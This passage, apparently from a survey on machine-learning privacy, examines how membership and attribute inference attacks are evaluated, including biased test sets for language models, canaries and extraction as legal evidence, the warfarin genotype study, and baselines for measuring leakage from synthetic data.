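The attacked model is the same in both columns, so the gains of 0.08 to 0.22 come from the choice of non-members. Across seven sources in the Pile, no attack on the official split exceeded 0.6, except on code from GitHub.

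Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached the same conclusion as Das and colleagues. Their blind classifier, which counted words, scored an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and at least 0.60 on every other post-cutoff set they could obtain. At least ten new attacks had relied on test sets of this kind. Meeus and colleagues then ran eleven attacks, including five recent ones meant to improve on older attacks, on six sources from the Pile, with members and non-members split at random. Every AUC fell between 0.47 and 0.54.

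These attacks used little compute, so the collapse in their performance does not show that language models leak nothing. The attacks of Hayes and colleagues, which used much more compute, did beat chance on randomly split data.

### Repairs that bring the problem back

A random split of web text leaves many non-members that partly repeat the training data. In the average GitHub non-member, 77% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training text. Duan and colleagues tried keeping only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, and the AUC of one attack on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79. They warned that this filter departs from the standard membership game because it keeps the non-members that least resemble the training data. Meeus and colleagues later ran their blind classifier, which does not query a model, on the filtered set, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on the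 same papers.

Wang and colleagues explain why even a mild version of this filter causes bias. Suppose the collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training set, the developer's deduplication deletes one. If both land in the test set, both survive, because the filter compares test documents only with training documents. Rare duplicated documents are then more common among non-members. The developer can avoid this by deduplicating the whole collection before splitting it, but an outsider cannot do so after training.

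A newer approach is to select members that resemble the non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by matching the two groups on text quality, date and vocabulary. A word classifier with no access to the model had an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance. The best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68, but much of this came from collections of school-style mathematics problems, where the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

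Shi and colleagues also built a version without matching the members to the non-members. On web pages about mathematics, this raised the AUC of a simple loss-based attack by 0.29 and lowered the compression-based attack's AUC by 0.31. A mismatch between the groups can therefore hide leakage as well as make it appear where there is none. The matched version is much better but still isn't a random split, because the researchers removed non-members that shared many 13-word sequences with the training data and did not filter the members in a corresponding way. A word classifier's score of 0.50 cannot rule out differences in longer phrases.

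A valid test set therefore has to meet four conditions:

1. Chance decides which records from a single pool go into training.
2. Every filter applies equally to members and non-members. If a developer trains only on pages above some quality score, non-members must pass the same threshold.
3. The researcher knows which records the model trained on. An announced cutoff date is weak evidence, since some developers add later data.
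4. A blind attack does no better than chance, including at the low false positive rates for which the researcher reports results.

The last condition can reveal a flawed test set, but a set that meets it may still be flawed, because a better blind attack might find a difference that the first one missed. Das and colleagues recommend models trained on random subsets of large public pools, for which the first three conditions are easy to meet. Where no such split exists, a researcher can still measure the bias. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the attacked model with one trained on entirely different data and runs the same attack on the same test set. Only accuracy above what the attack achieves on this substitute counts as evidence of membership. An attribute inference score similarly needs a baseline from an attacker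 who never used the release.

### Why a good attack is not a proof

With a valid test set, researchers can measure how well an attack works on a model whose training data they know. But authors, newspapers and artists who sue AI developers want to show that a particular commercial model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference on ordinary data cannot prove this.

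Their argument starts from what a court would need to know. Let $x$ be the claimant's work, $D_0$ the developer's training data without $x$, and $T(f,x)$ the attack's score for a model $f$. The claimant accuses the developer if the score falls in some range $S$. The false positive rate is the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the work:

$$\text{FPR} = P_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\right].$$

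The probability is over models trained without $x$. A researcher can train hundreds of these for a small image classifier, as LiRA does, but a claimant against a commercial developer does not know $D_0$ or the training procedure and could not afford to repeat the training.

Claimants might instead run the attack on other works the model certainly did not train on and count the false positives. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail even if those works are a perfect match. Suppose half of the models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it and the rest have a loss of 1, perhaps because its style suits some training runs. The loss on every other unused work is always 1. A claimant who accuses whenever the loss is below 0.5 would see no false positives on the other works, yet would accuse half of the developers who did not train on $x$.

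A claimant could also compare the published work with versions that nobody published. Zhang and colleagues test this idea with an invented example. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that the books could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data and trains on the rest. The model would still have a lower loss on the real text than on the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages mention Harry Potter. Publishing the books changed the other training records, so removing the books does not recreate the data that would exist if they had never been published.

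### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. In the first, the data owner plants a canary, a random string that has no other reason to be on the web. A newspaper might draw one code at random from 1,000 and hide it in the source of a web page, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. The newspaper later computes the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and claims that the model was trained on its page only if the planted code has one of the ten lowest losses.

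If the model never trained on the page, the newspaper's random choice had no effect on the model. Whatever the model's losses are, only ten codes can be in the lowest ten, so the chance that the newspaper happened to plant one of them is at most 10 in 1,000. In general, for a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible codes and a cutoff at rank $k$,

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

The newspaper supplies the randomness, so nobody needs to train another model. The bound holds even for the badly behaved model above, because the newspaper is unlikely to draw the one code on which that model behaves oddly. The newspaper has to show that it chose the code at random beforehand, for example by depositing it with a notary. If another website copied the page with its hidden code, a positive result would not show which copy the developer used.

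A test with a low false positive rate may still fail to detect anything. Meeus and colleagues examined made-up passages of 100 tokens that researchers planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The attack that worked best on the most repeated passages had an AUC of 0.54 for passages planted 10 times, 0.62 for 100 times and 0.70 for 1,000 times, so a newspaper that hid one code on one page probably wouldn't be able to detect it.

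The second kind of evidence is a watermark. A program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and slightly favours green words when generating text. If a developer trains on enough of this text, its model also outputs too many green words, and the text's owner can calculate how unlikely that excess would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that the watermark is detectable when only 5% of the training text carries it. But 5% of a web-scale training set is far more than one publisher could supply. Human authors who wanted to watermark their writing would also have to let a program alter their wording.

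Verbatim extraction can also provide evidence of membership. If a short prompt makes a model output a long, distinctive passage word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a 50-token passage had only two equally likely options at each token, there would be about $10^{15}$ continuations, and trying 1,000 prompts would give a rate of about one in a trillion. The estimate is rough because real continuations are not equally likely. The model could also have learned a famous paragraph from another record, such as a review that quoted it.

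### A novelist's claim

Suppose a novelist who published a book in 2012 suspects that a developer trained a commercial model on it. The model's loss on the book is lower than on 99% of novels published after the training cutoff. A court should give this little weight because novels from 2012 differ from recent ones in much more than membership. Other novels from 2012 would be a fairer comparison, but the developer may have trained on those too. If the novelist compares the book with its unpublished drafts, the developer can argue that reviews and plot summaries in the training data lowered the model's loss on the published version.

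Canaries would help with the novelist's next book, but she cannot add them to copies that are already online. That leaves extraction, and a model is much more likely to reproduce a bestseller whose passages appear on hundreds of sites than a little-known novel that appeared once in the training data. If her novel is little known, she would probably need the developer's own records, for example through a court order. Zhang and colleagues' argument does not show whether the developer used the book, and an unreliable test is no better as evidence that the developer did not.

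### Whether many documents can settle it

Claimants often have more than one document, which is the main reply to this pessimism. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing attacks do work on language models when the attacker combines evidence from many documents. The controlled experiment on OLMo 2 by Banaei and colleagues supports this. To have an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false positive rate, the test needed 13 matched pairs of documents with a nearly perfect reference model. It needed 14 pairs with a reference model that had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published model from before that stage of training.

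The experiment weakens the objection that nobody can sample models trained without the document. When a developer publishes its data and training recipe, a university group can retrain part of a small model and come close to doing so. The objection still holds for commercial models whose data and recipe are secret, because the claimant has neither the reference model nor matched documents randomly excluded from training.

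Testing a larger collection does not solve this, because averaging over more documents removes random variation but not the general gain that Banaei and colleagues also measured on papers they had not inserted. A publisher that compared 10,000 of its papers with unrelated text could become very confident that the developer had used them, even if the developer had trained only on other publishers' papers.

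Identifying individual documents remains difficult even with the best reference model. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for existing attacks that limits the expected share of non-members among the records an attack flags. Banaei and colleagues used a standard statistical procedure with the same aim and set the limit at 5%. With their main score, the procedure identified no members, even when half of the candidates were members. With an adjusted score, it identified about 54 of 4,832 when half were members, and essentially none when 5% or fewer were.

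Claimants may also be dishonest. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an honest developer who trains on text from the web, where anyone can publish. A disgruntled author could plant text designed to make a membership test falsely indicate that the developer trained on the author's work, and then sue.

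## Attribute inference against predictive models

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little fails to prevent clots, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for much of the difference, so researchers fit models that predict the dose from these genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. They often publish the model and keep the patients' records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tried to use such a model to infer a patient's genes from their dose.

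### The warfarin study

The model is a linear regression fitted to the records of 2,644 patients, with another 853 held back. The attacker has this model and the target's stable dose, and knows how common each value of each field is and how large the model's errors usually are. In one version of the attack, the attacker also knows the target's age, race, height and weight, and in the other, every field except the gene.

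The attacker then tries each possible genotype in turn. VKORC1 has three. Suppose a patient takes 21 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg:

| Genotype | Share of patients | Dose the model predicts | Error | Height of the bell curve at that error (peak = 1) | Share × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 42 mg | −21 mg | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | −11 mg | 0.55 | 0.19 |
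| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | −1 mg | 0.995 | 0.30 |

A/A has the highest product, and dividing that product by the sum of all three gives A/A a probability of 57%. An attacker who doesn't know a field such as weight repeats the calculation for every possible weight and adds up the results, counting common weights more.

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is correct for 36% of patients, while the attack was correct for up to 58%. A regression that Fredrikson and colleagues fitted directly to predict the genotype was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common genotype is correct for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the direct regression was more accurate.

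The attack did slightly better on patients in the training data than on those held back. For VKORC1, it was 3 points more accurate and its AUC was 4 points higher. For CYP2C9, the gaps were 1.5 and 2 points. (The paper's introduction gives 4% as the gap in accuracy, but in its detailed results that figure is the gap in AUC.) The difference persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the split 100 times, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

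So only about three of the 22 points depended on the patient being in the training data. An attacker would gain the rest against any warfarin patient, including one who had never joined a study. The attacker might not even need this model, since by early 2013 researchers had published more than 50 papers looking for formulas that link these genes to the dose.

Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defence. With ε of 1 or less, the attack on the noisy regression was equally accurate for training patients and others, and at ε = 1 it beat the 36% baseline by only five points. They then simulated a 90-day clinical trial in which the model chose the first doses. At ε of 5 or less, patients faced a higher risk of stroke, bleeding or death than under the usual fixed starting dose, with mortality up to 1.26 times as high. Only three points of the attack's original 22-point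 advantage over the baseline came from the patients' own records, so the noise mostly removed the general link between gene and dose, which doctors need to choose a dose.

### Trying each value in turn

The same recipe works on any model that predicts one field from others. The attacker fills in each possible value of the unknown field, queries the model with each completed record, checks how well the answer fits what is known about the person, and weights the result by how common that value is. Let $v$ be the fields the attacker knows, $y$ the true value of the field that the model predicts (its label), and $M_y(v,t)$ the probability the model gives to $y$ when the attacker fills in the value $t$. The attacker guesses

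$$\hat t_{\text{attack}} = \arg\max_t\; P[t \mid v]\cdot M_y(v,t).$$

Imputation uses no model of this kind. Statisticians have filled gaps in survey data since the 1970s by picking the likeliest value given the other fields:

$$\hat t_{\text{imputation}} = \arg\max_t\; P[t \mid v].$$

The first factor is the same in both. The second factor, $M_y(v,t)$, is the model's estimate of $P[y \mid v,t]$, and Bayes' rule gives

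$$P[t \mid v, y] = \frac{P[t \mid v]\; P[y \mid v,t]}{P[y \mid v]}.$$

The denominator does not depend on $t$, so if a model has learned only general patterns, the attack is imputation with the label as an additional known field.

Suppose an insurer knows that a 64-year-old woman from postcode 4021 has lung cancer and wants to know whether she smokes. A quarter of people her age in that postcode smoke. The hospital's model gives a 12% probability of lung cancer when the insurer enters "smoker" and 1% for "non-smoker". Multiplying these by the 25% of people who smoke and the 75% who don't gives 0.03 and 0.0075, so the probability that she smokes rises from 25% to 80%. An insurer without the model could get the same 80% from public figures on smoking and lung cancer.

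If the patient's record was in the training data and the model overfitted to it, the model might return 60% for "smoker" instead of 12%, which would raise the insurer's estimate to 95%. An accuracy score for the attack combines population inference, which accounts for the rise from 25% to 80%, with record-specific leakage, which accounts for the rise from 80% to 95%.

### Attribute advantage

Yeom and colleagues separated them by changing their membership game. The challenger now hides one field of the record, and the attacker guesses that field instead of membership. The attribute advantage is

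$$P[\text{correct} \mid \text{member}] - P[\text{correct} \mid \text{non-member}].$$

On this measure, the warfarin attack on VKORC1 scores about 0.03. Yeom and colleagues also defined an alternative, which subtracts the accuracy of the best guess possible without the model. They used the first measure in their analysis because a model that had learned a general trend well would score highly on the alternative even if it revealed nothing particular about its training records.

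They worked out the advantage for a yes-or-no field whose two values are equally common. Let τ be the amount by which the model's output changes when the field changes, and let σ be the standard deviation of the model's errors. The attacker picks the value that gives the smaller error and is right with probability $\Phi(\tau/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An overfitted model has a smaller σ for training records than for others. With σ = 1 for members and σ = 2 for non-members:

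| Influence of the field, τ | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 0.15 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

In the last row, the attacker is almost always right but the advantage is close to zero, because the field affects the output so strongly that the attacker can infer it from anyone's outcome. A very accurate attack can therefore involve almost no record-specific leakage.

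A membership test can also be used to infer an attribute. The attacker fills in each possible value, runs the membership test on each completed record, and, among the values the test labels as members, picks the one most common in the population. On the warfarin data, this did better than trying genotypes directly. On a set of film ratings, none of the attacks Yeom and colleagues tried could infer whether a user had rated a particular film, probably because one film among nearly 18,000 had little influence on the model.

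Attribute inference is usually harder than membership inference. If the attacker guesses one of $m$ values at random and answers only when the membership test returns "member", the attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by $m$. For a gene with six possible combinations, a membership advantage of 0.3 becomes 0.05. Zhao, in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, reports models that were vulnerable to membership inference but gave an attacker negligible advantage in inferring 15 missing fields. One likely reason is that the attacker must distinguish the true record from a near copy with a few fields changed, whereas a normal membership test compares it with another person's record.

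### Imputation as a competitor

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared published attacks with an imputer that had no access to the target model. The imputer was a neural network trained on separate records from the same population. They used two large public datasets. Census19 has 1.7 million US census records, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. Texas-100X has 925,128 hospital stays, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures the patient had. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network as the target model on 50,000 records and attacked two fields.

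The attacks differ in how they use the model's output. The attack by Yeom and colleagues uses the membership test described above. A second attack picks the value that gives the true label the highest probability, and a third does the same after multiplying this probability by the imputer's. In CSMIA, proposed by Mehnaz and colleagues, the attacker first finds which values make the model return the correct label. If only one does, the attacker picks it. If all of them do, the attacker picks the value with the highest confidence, and if none do, the one with the lowest.

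| Share of correct guesses | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation, no model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model's confidence × imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

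Jayaraman and Evans point out that always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of the four settings, although the confidence attack tied with it on gender in the Texas data. The attacks that scored 6% on race ignore how common each value is. Race has seven possible values in this dataset, so such an attacker can easily guess a rare one for nearly everybody.

They write that imputation outperformed those same three attacks, but in their table two of the attacks scored 63% for gender in the census data, against 59% for imputation. Their imputation formula does not use the label, which here is income. Income is somewhat predictive of gender, so the attacks may have gained from this extra known field rather than from the training records. This could also explain why multiplying the model's confidence by the imputer's probability added one to five points in every column.

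### The hundred likeliest records

Average accuracy can fail to reflect the most important harm. If 72% of patients are not Hispanic, an attacker can reach 72% accuracy by guessing that no one is Hispanic, without identifying any Hispanic patients. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had the attacker rank 10,000 training records by how likely each was to have a chosen minority value, and measured the precision of the top 100. For Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data, random picks would be right 28% of the time.

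They also introduced a white-box attack. The attacker takes some complete records, sets ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them and runs them through the network. The attacker then finds the ten neurons (the units that compute intermediate values inside the network) whose outputs correlate best with the patients' true ethnicity. For each target, the score is a weighted average of those ten outputs. The precision of each method depended on how many complete records the attacker had from the same population:

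| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The black-box attack alone did no better than random picks. The two combined rows use a decision tree that takes in both scores, and Jayaraman and Evans lead their paper with these figures. With 5,000 records, the combined white-box attack's 0.64 is within the error margin of imputation's 0.62. With 50 records, access to the model more than doubled the attacker's precision.

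The results also depend on the population the attacker can sample from. When the attacker's 5,000 records came only from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, imputation fell to 0.44 and the white-box attack alone scored 0.49. When the attacker had 500 census records from thinly populated areas, imputation identified Asian people with a precision of 0.46, compared with 0.85 for the white-box attack.

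Part of the white-box attack's advantage comes from the weakness of the imputer it was compared with. With 50 hospital records, the imputer did worse than random picks. In the census data, its precision was 0.91 with 5,000 records, 0.25 with 500 and 0.55 with 50, so it did worse with 500 records than with 50. Only about 30 of those 500 people would have been Asian, and a simpler method than a neural network might have made better use of so few examples. The gap at small sample sizes is therefore an upper estimate of what the model adds.

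### Checking whether the records mattered

A white-box attack that beats imputation could be drawing on the training records or on population patterns that the network learned from them. Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients with a low score for being Hispanic under imputation (below 0.30) and a very high score under the white-box attack (above 0.90). On average, 76 of the 10,000 candidates met both conditions, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. The model's release exposed these Hispanic patients the most, because an attacker with only general knowledge would have guessed wrong about them.

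Jayaraman and Evans then ran a group version of the with-and-without test by removing those 39 patients from the training data and retraining the model. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. Most of the exposure therefore did not depend on the patients' own records. The other 16 of the original 39 may have been exposed by their own records, or retraining may have moved borderline cases across the two thresholds.

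They also compared members with non-members. The white-box attack's precision on the hospital data was 0.49 for members and 0.48 for non-members, and on the census data it was 0.88 and 0.89. These models were trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, so a large gap would be surprising. The model they trained without noise on the hospital data had overfitted, with 61% accuracy on its training records and 46% on others, so the same comparison on that model would have been a harder test of their conclusion. Even with noise, one combination of the white-box attack and imputation scored 0.62 on members and 0.55 on non-members, a difference larger than the stated error margins. The results are good evidence that most of the inference came from population patterns, but weaker evidence that none of it came from individual records.

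### Why noise did not stop the attack

Differential privacy limits attribute advantage. An attribute attack can be converted into a membership attack with the same advantage, so the upper bound of 0.46 on membership advantage at ε = 1 also applies to attribute advantage.

Jayaraman and Evans instead measured the gap between an attacker with the model and an imputer without it. Adding noise at ε = 1 barely changed the white-box attack's precision on the hospital data, which stayed at 0.49 with 5,000 known records and went from 0.47 to 0.46 with 50. But the model's accuracy on new patients fell by about a third, from 46% to 30%. On the census data, the attack's precision rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88, because the ten chosen neurons correlated more strongly with race after noisy training.

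For the noisy hospital model, precision differed by 0.01 between members and non-members, which measures what a patient's own record contributed. With 50 known records, the white-box attack and imputation differed in precision by 0.22, which measures how much the model helped the attacker. Differential privacy does not limit this second difference, because no single patient's record produces the link between ethnicity and the other fields.

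Noise did defeat the attack on the warfarin model, probably because the model had only 2,644 training patients. Noise large enough to hide one of them also blurred the pattern, while a pattern across 50,000 records can survive similar protection. The type of release also matters. At the same ε, the attacker predicted VKORC1 genotypes better from Fredrikson and colleagues' differentially private histogram, a table of noisy counts, than from their noisy regression.

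### Why they still call it a privacy risk

Jayaraman and Evans agree that releasing a model adds no risk when the population pattern is public and the attacker could use it without the model. They are concerned about patterns that are not public. An attacker with records of only 50 hospital patients cannot work out how ethnicity relates to length of stay, charges and type of admission, but a network trained on 50,000 records has learned much of that relationship, and releasing the network exposes it to the attacker. *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, Jayaraman's summary of the work, calls this disclosure a severe privacy risk when the distribution is private.

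The argument is close to Cormode's point about the genetic study, and it returns to the dispute over premise 1 about whether the resulting inference wrongs anyone. Jayaraman and Evans want researchers to report the two kinds of inference separately, rather than call everything leakage, because the remedies differ. Withholding a record stops only leakage specific to that record, so to protect a population pattern the owner has to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals.

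The size of the risk depends on what attackers already know, which the model's owner can only guess. The same model barely helped an attacker with 5,000 hospital records infer Hispanic ethnicity, but it greatly helped an attacker with 50.

### Attacks on the most exposed groups

Later work has mostly sought stronger attacks. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, argue that averaging an attack's success over the whole dataset hides groups for whom it works very well. An attacker who could find those groups could target only them.

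The method needs only black-box access to the model and no sample of similar records. Suppose that nearly all high earners among the men in a training set are married, while marriage and income are only weakly related among the women. When the attacker changes "married" to "single" in a high-earning man's record, the model's confidence in "high income" will drop sharply, but for a woman it will hardly change. The attacker can compare confidence scores across many records to rank groups by how strongly the hidden field is correlated with the label, and then attack only the top group.

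Kabir and colleagues built 19 training sets from each of the two datasets that Jayaraman and Evans used, varying the correlation between the hidden field and the label. Both attacks that used only the model's answers became more accurate as the correlation grew. Imputation did not match these gains because its auxiliary records still had the original correlation. When the researchers raised the correlation among women and lowered it among men, the attacks did better on women, and they did better on men when the change was reversed.

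The comparison with imputation does not separate members from non-members. The signal is a correlation across a whole group, and deleting one married man's record would barely change it. When the training set's correlation differs from the population's, the attacker learns something about how the data owner's sample differs from the population, which is closer to distribution inference than to leakage from one person's record. The defence Kabir and colleagues propose fits this reading, since it balances correlations between groups instead of limiting the influence of single records.

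Their objection to averages is fair for the accuracy table above, but weaker for the top-100 test, which uses the 100 records each method predicts most confidently. Imputation can therefore also concentrate on the easiest cases, and with 5,000 known records it matched the best attack.

*DeSIA* (2025) calls the general difficulty "the imputation issue" and notes that recent attacks, many of them on image models, are scored both with and without access to the model. This is better than comparing with the most common value, but it measures what the model adds, which is what Jayaraman and Evans asked about. An attack could easily score higher with the model than without it even if the model was trained entirely on other people.

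The problem is clearest when the attacked model is an imputation model, such as one that fills gaps in a patient's heart-rate readings. The model is built to reconstruct missing readings, so a good reconstruction is expected even for a patient who was not in the training data. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) therefore compares the model's reconstruction of a record with that of a separate reference model that has not memorised the record. If the attacked model reconstructs the missing readings noticeably better, that is evidence that it was trained on the patient's record.

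## Choosing the baseline

An attribute inference score means little without a baseline. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) give the example of an attacker who guesses that every construction worker in a dataset is male and is right 98% of the time. Because 98% of construction workers are men, the release has exposed nobody. Yet the data owner could report 48 percentage points of leakage, or none, depending on the baseline.

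### Four baselines, from weakest to strongest

The weakest baseline is to guess from overall frequencies. If half the people in the dataset are men, this guess is right 50% of the time, so an attack that is right 98% of the time seems to leak 48 points. This baseline removes only the success that comes from one value being common. Any link between the known fields and the unknown one still counts as leakage. This is why the warfarin attack looked 22 points better than guessing, although only about three of those points depended on the patient's own record.

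A stronger baseline guesses the most common value among similar people. Among construction workers that value is "male", so the baseline is right 98% of the time and the apparent leak disappears. The baseline is less reliable if the group is too broad or too small. If the group is all manual workers, and 80% of them are men, 18 percentage points of common knowledge still count as leakage. If the group is the three builders in one village, the target's own record may decide which value is most common, and the baseline then includes the leak it was meant to help measure. A leave-one-out comparison avoids the second problem by removing the target before finding the most common value.

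The next baseline runs the same attack on non-members. The owner holds back some people's records before making the release, then attacks the held-back people and the included people in exactly the same way. Yeom and colleagues' attribute advantage is this comparison. Anonymeter, a tool that Matteo Giomi and colleagues presented in 2022, applies it to synthetic data and calls the held-back people the control group. For each target, the attacker finds the synthetic row that best matches the known fields and copies the unknown field from it. The risk score is

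$$\frac{\text{success on members} - \text{success on the control group}}{1 - \text{success on the control group}}.$$

With 95% success on members and 75% on the control group, the score is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, so the attack closes 80% of the gap between the control result and perfect guessing. For the construction workers, both rates are 98%, so the score is zero. Comparing against a control group discounts every pattern the attack could have found without the target's record, and it doesn't require deciding who counts as similar. However, the score measures only what this attack can get out of this release, and an informed outsider might do better with no release at all.

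Francis and Wagner therefore propose the strongest baseline, the best available predictor trained on the original data minus the target. They leave that data unanonymised because anonymisation damages general patterns as well as individual records. Suppose the owner scrambles a fifth of the entries, and the attack is then right for about 90% of included construction workers and 80% of held-back ones. Anonymeter's formula gives 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. But a predictor trained on the real records is right 98% of the time. Because this is better than the attack, nothing has leaked on this measure. An owner who relied on the lower baseline might withhold useful data or scramble it further unnecessarily.

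Their method also takes less computation, because the owner makes the release only once. In their software, the owner sets aside up to 1,000 targets at a time and trains a random forest, a standard prediction method, on everyone else's records. The baseline's precision can be too high if those records include near-copies of a target's record, as with joint bank accounts. When Francis and Wagner planted copies of each target's record in the training data, the baseline's precision rose noticeably. Settings that discourage overfitting removed most of the effect when there were one or two copies, but they also made the baseline about 10% less precise.

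### Attacks that are sure about only a few people

Averages can hide a successful attribute attack, as they can a membership attack that exposes a few people with near certainty. Francis and Wagner cite a well-known attack on Netflix ratings in which the researchers were highly confident about only two of 50 targets, so an average over all 50 would probably have looked harmless. They also cite an attack on online course records that produced three confident matches out of 135.

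They therefore let the attacker decline to guess. Recall, in their usage, is the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a guess. Each guess comes with a confidence score, and raising the threshold for that score usually raises precision and lowers recall. They combine the two into one number:

$$\text{PRC} = P\cdot\left(1-\left(\frac{\log_{10}R}{\log_{10}R_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

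Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and they suggest $R_{\min} = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 3$. If the attacker guesses about everyone, the score equals the precision. If the attacker guesses about one person in 100, the score is 87.5% of the precision, and at one in 1,000 it is 58%. They reject the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, because it gives the same value to an attack that guesses about a tenth of the people and is always right as to one that guesses about everyone and is right a tenth of the time.

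The same calculation applies to the baseline, whose predictions may also be more confident for some people than for others. The final score puts the best result for the attack and the best result for the baseline into Anonymeter's formula. Suppose an attack is right 62% of the time overall and 95% of the time for the 1% of people with its most confident predictions, while the baseline is right 60% of the time at any confidence threshold. Without recall, the score is 0.02/0.40, or 0.05. With recall, the attack's best result is 0.95 × 0.875, or 0.83, and the score rises to 0.58. Francis and Wagner consider anything below 0.5 safe, so including recall changes the rating from safe to at risk. If the baseline were also right 90% of the time for its own most confident 1%, the score would fall back to 0.21.

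To see how often this matters, they ran 8,883 attacks on nine public datasets after randomly swapping values between records. They compared their measure with an older one that uses a control group but ignores recall. With 80% of the values swapped, both measures rated every attack safe. With only 20% swapped, over 25% of all the attacks were safe by the older measure but scored above 0.5 on theirs. The opposite disagreement occurred in about 1.5% of attacks. Recall explains much of the gap. When they kept their own baseline but made the attacker guess about everyone, 17% of all the attacks were rated safe even though they scored above 0.5 on the full measure.

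The paper calls the older verdicts incorrect, but it judges correctness only by its own score. It also assumes the attacker knows fields that make most people unique, which favours the attacker. The experiment therefore shows that the two measures can disagree often on weakly protected data, but not how many real releases owners have wrongly passed as safe.

The discount for low recall is a choice too. At a recall of one in 1,000, an attack with 96% precision against a 20% baseline scores just under 0.5, which counts as safe. Francis and Wagner argue that nobody would bother with an attack that so rarely works. That may be true of someone who wants to know about one neighbour, but a company could run it on everybody in a country at almost no extra cost.

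### Baselines richer than the attacker

The strongest objection to training the baseline on the original data is that no real attacker has that data. Francis and Wagner accept this and say their baseline represents what an attacker could in principle know. That seems harmless in the construction worker example, since anyone can find out that most builders are men. But suppose a hospital's records show that 90% of patients with a certain rare job and postcode have a particular infection, and nobody outside the hospital knows this. A predictor trained on the records will be right about these patients 90% of the time, and so will an attacker who uses the release. The score will be zero, even though the attacker has learned something from the release that no outsider could have known.

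Under the with-and-without test, this is population inference, so a low leakage score is correct. But Jayaraman and Evans worried about this kind of disclosure.

On the scrambled professions data, the attack guessed correctly for 90% of the included workers and 80% of the held-back ones. If the two groups were alike, the 10 extra points came from the included workers' own records and count as record-specific leakage under the with-and-without test. Comparing the attack with a 98% baseline hides this leakage, because it compares a release made with the record to the original data without it, while the with-and-without test compares two releases.

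A 2026 study of medical data shows how this can look in practice. Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, attacked three generators that build each synthetic row by blending the records of a few similar real people. They split each dataset in half, made synthetic data from one half and kept the other as auxiliary data. They then trained two simple classifiers, one on the synthetic rows and one on the real auxiliary rows, to predict each field from the others for the people behind the synthetic data. The table shows the share of fields that the synthetic rows predicted better:

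| Dataset | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (449 people) | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| HIV patients (2,139 people) | 100% | 88% | 28% |
| California housing (20,640 records) | 89% | 78% | 0% |

Real records are normally better training data than synthetic ones, so the results for SMOTE and Avatar are strong evidence that the synthetic rows stay too close to the people they came from. Simulant's low figures are much weaker evidence of safety. On the housing data, where Simulant scored 0%, a separate attack with all the real records traced 1.8% of the synthetic rows to the record they started from, compared with about 0.005% for random guessing. The table also counts fields without showing the size of each difference, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one.

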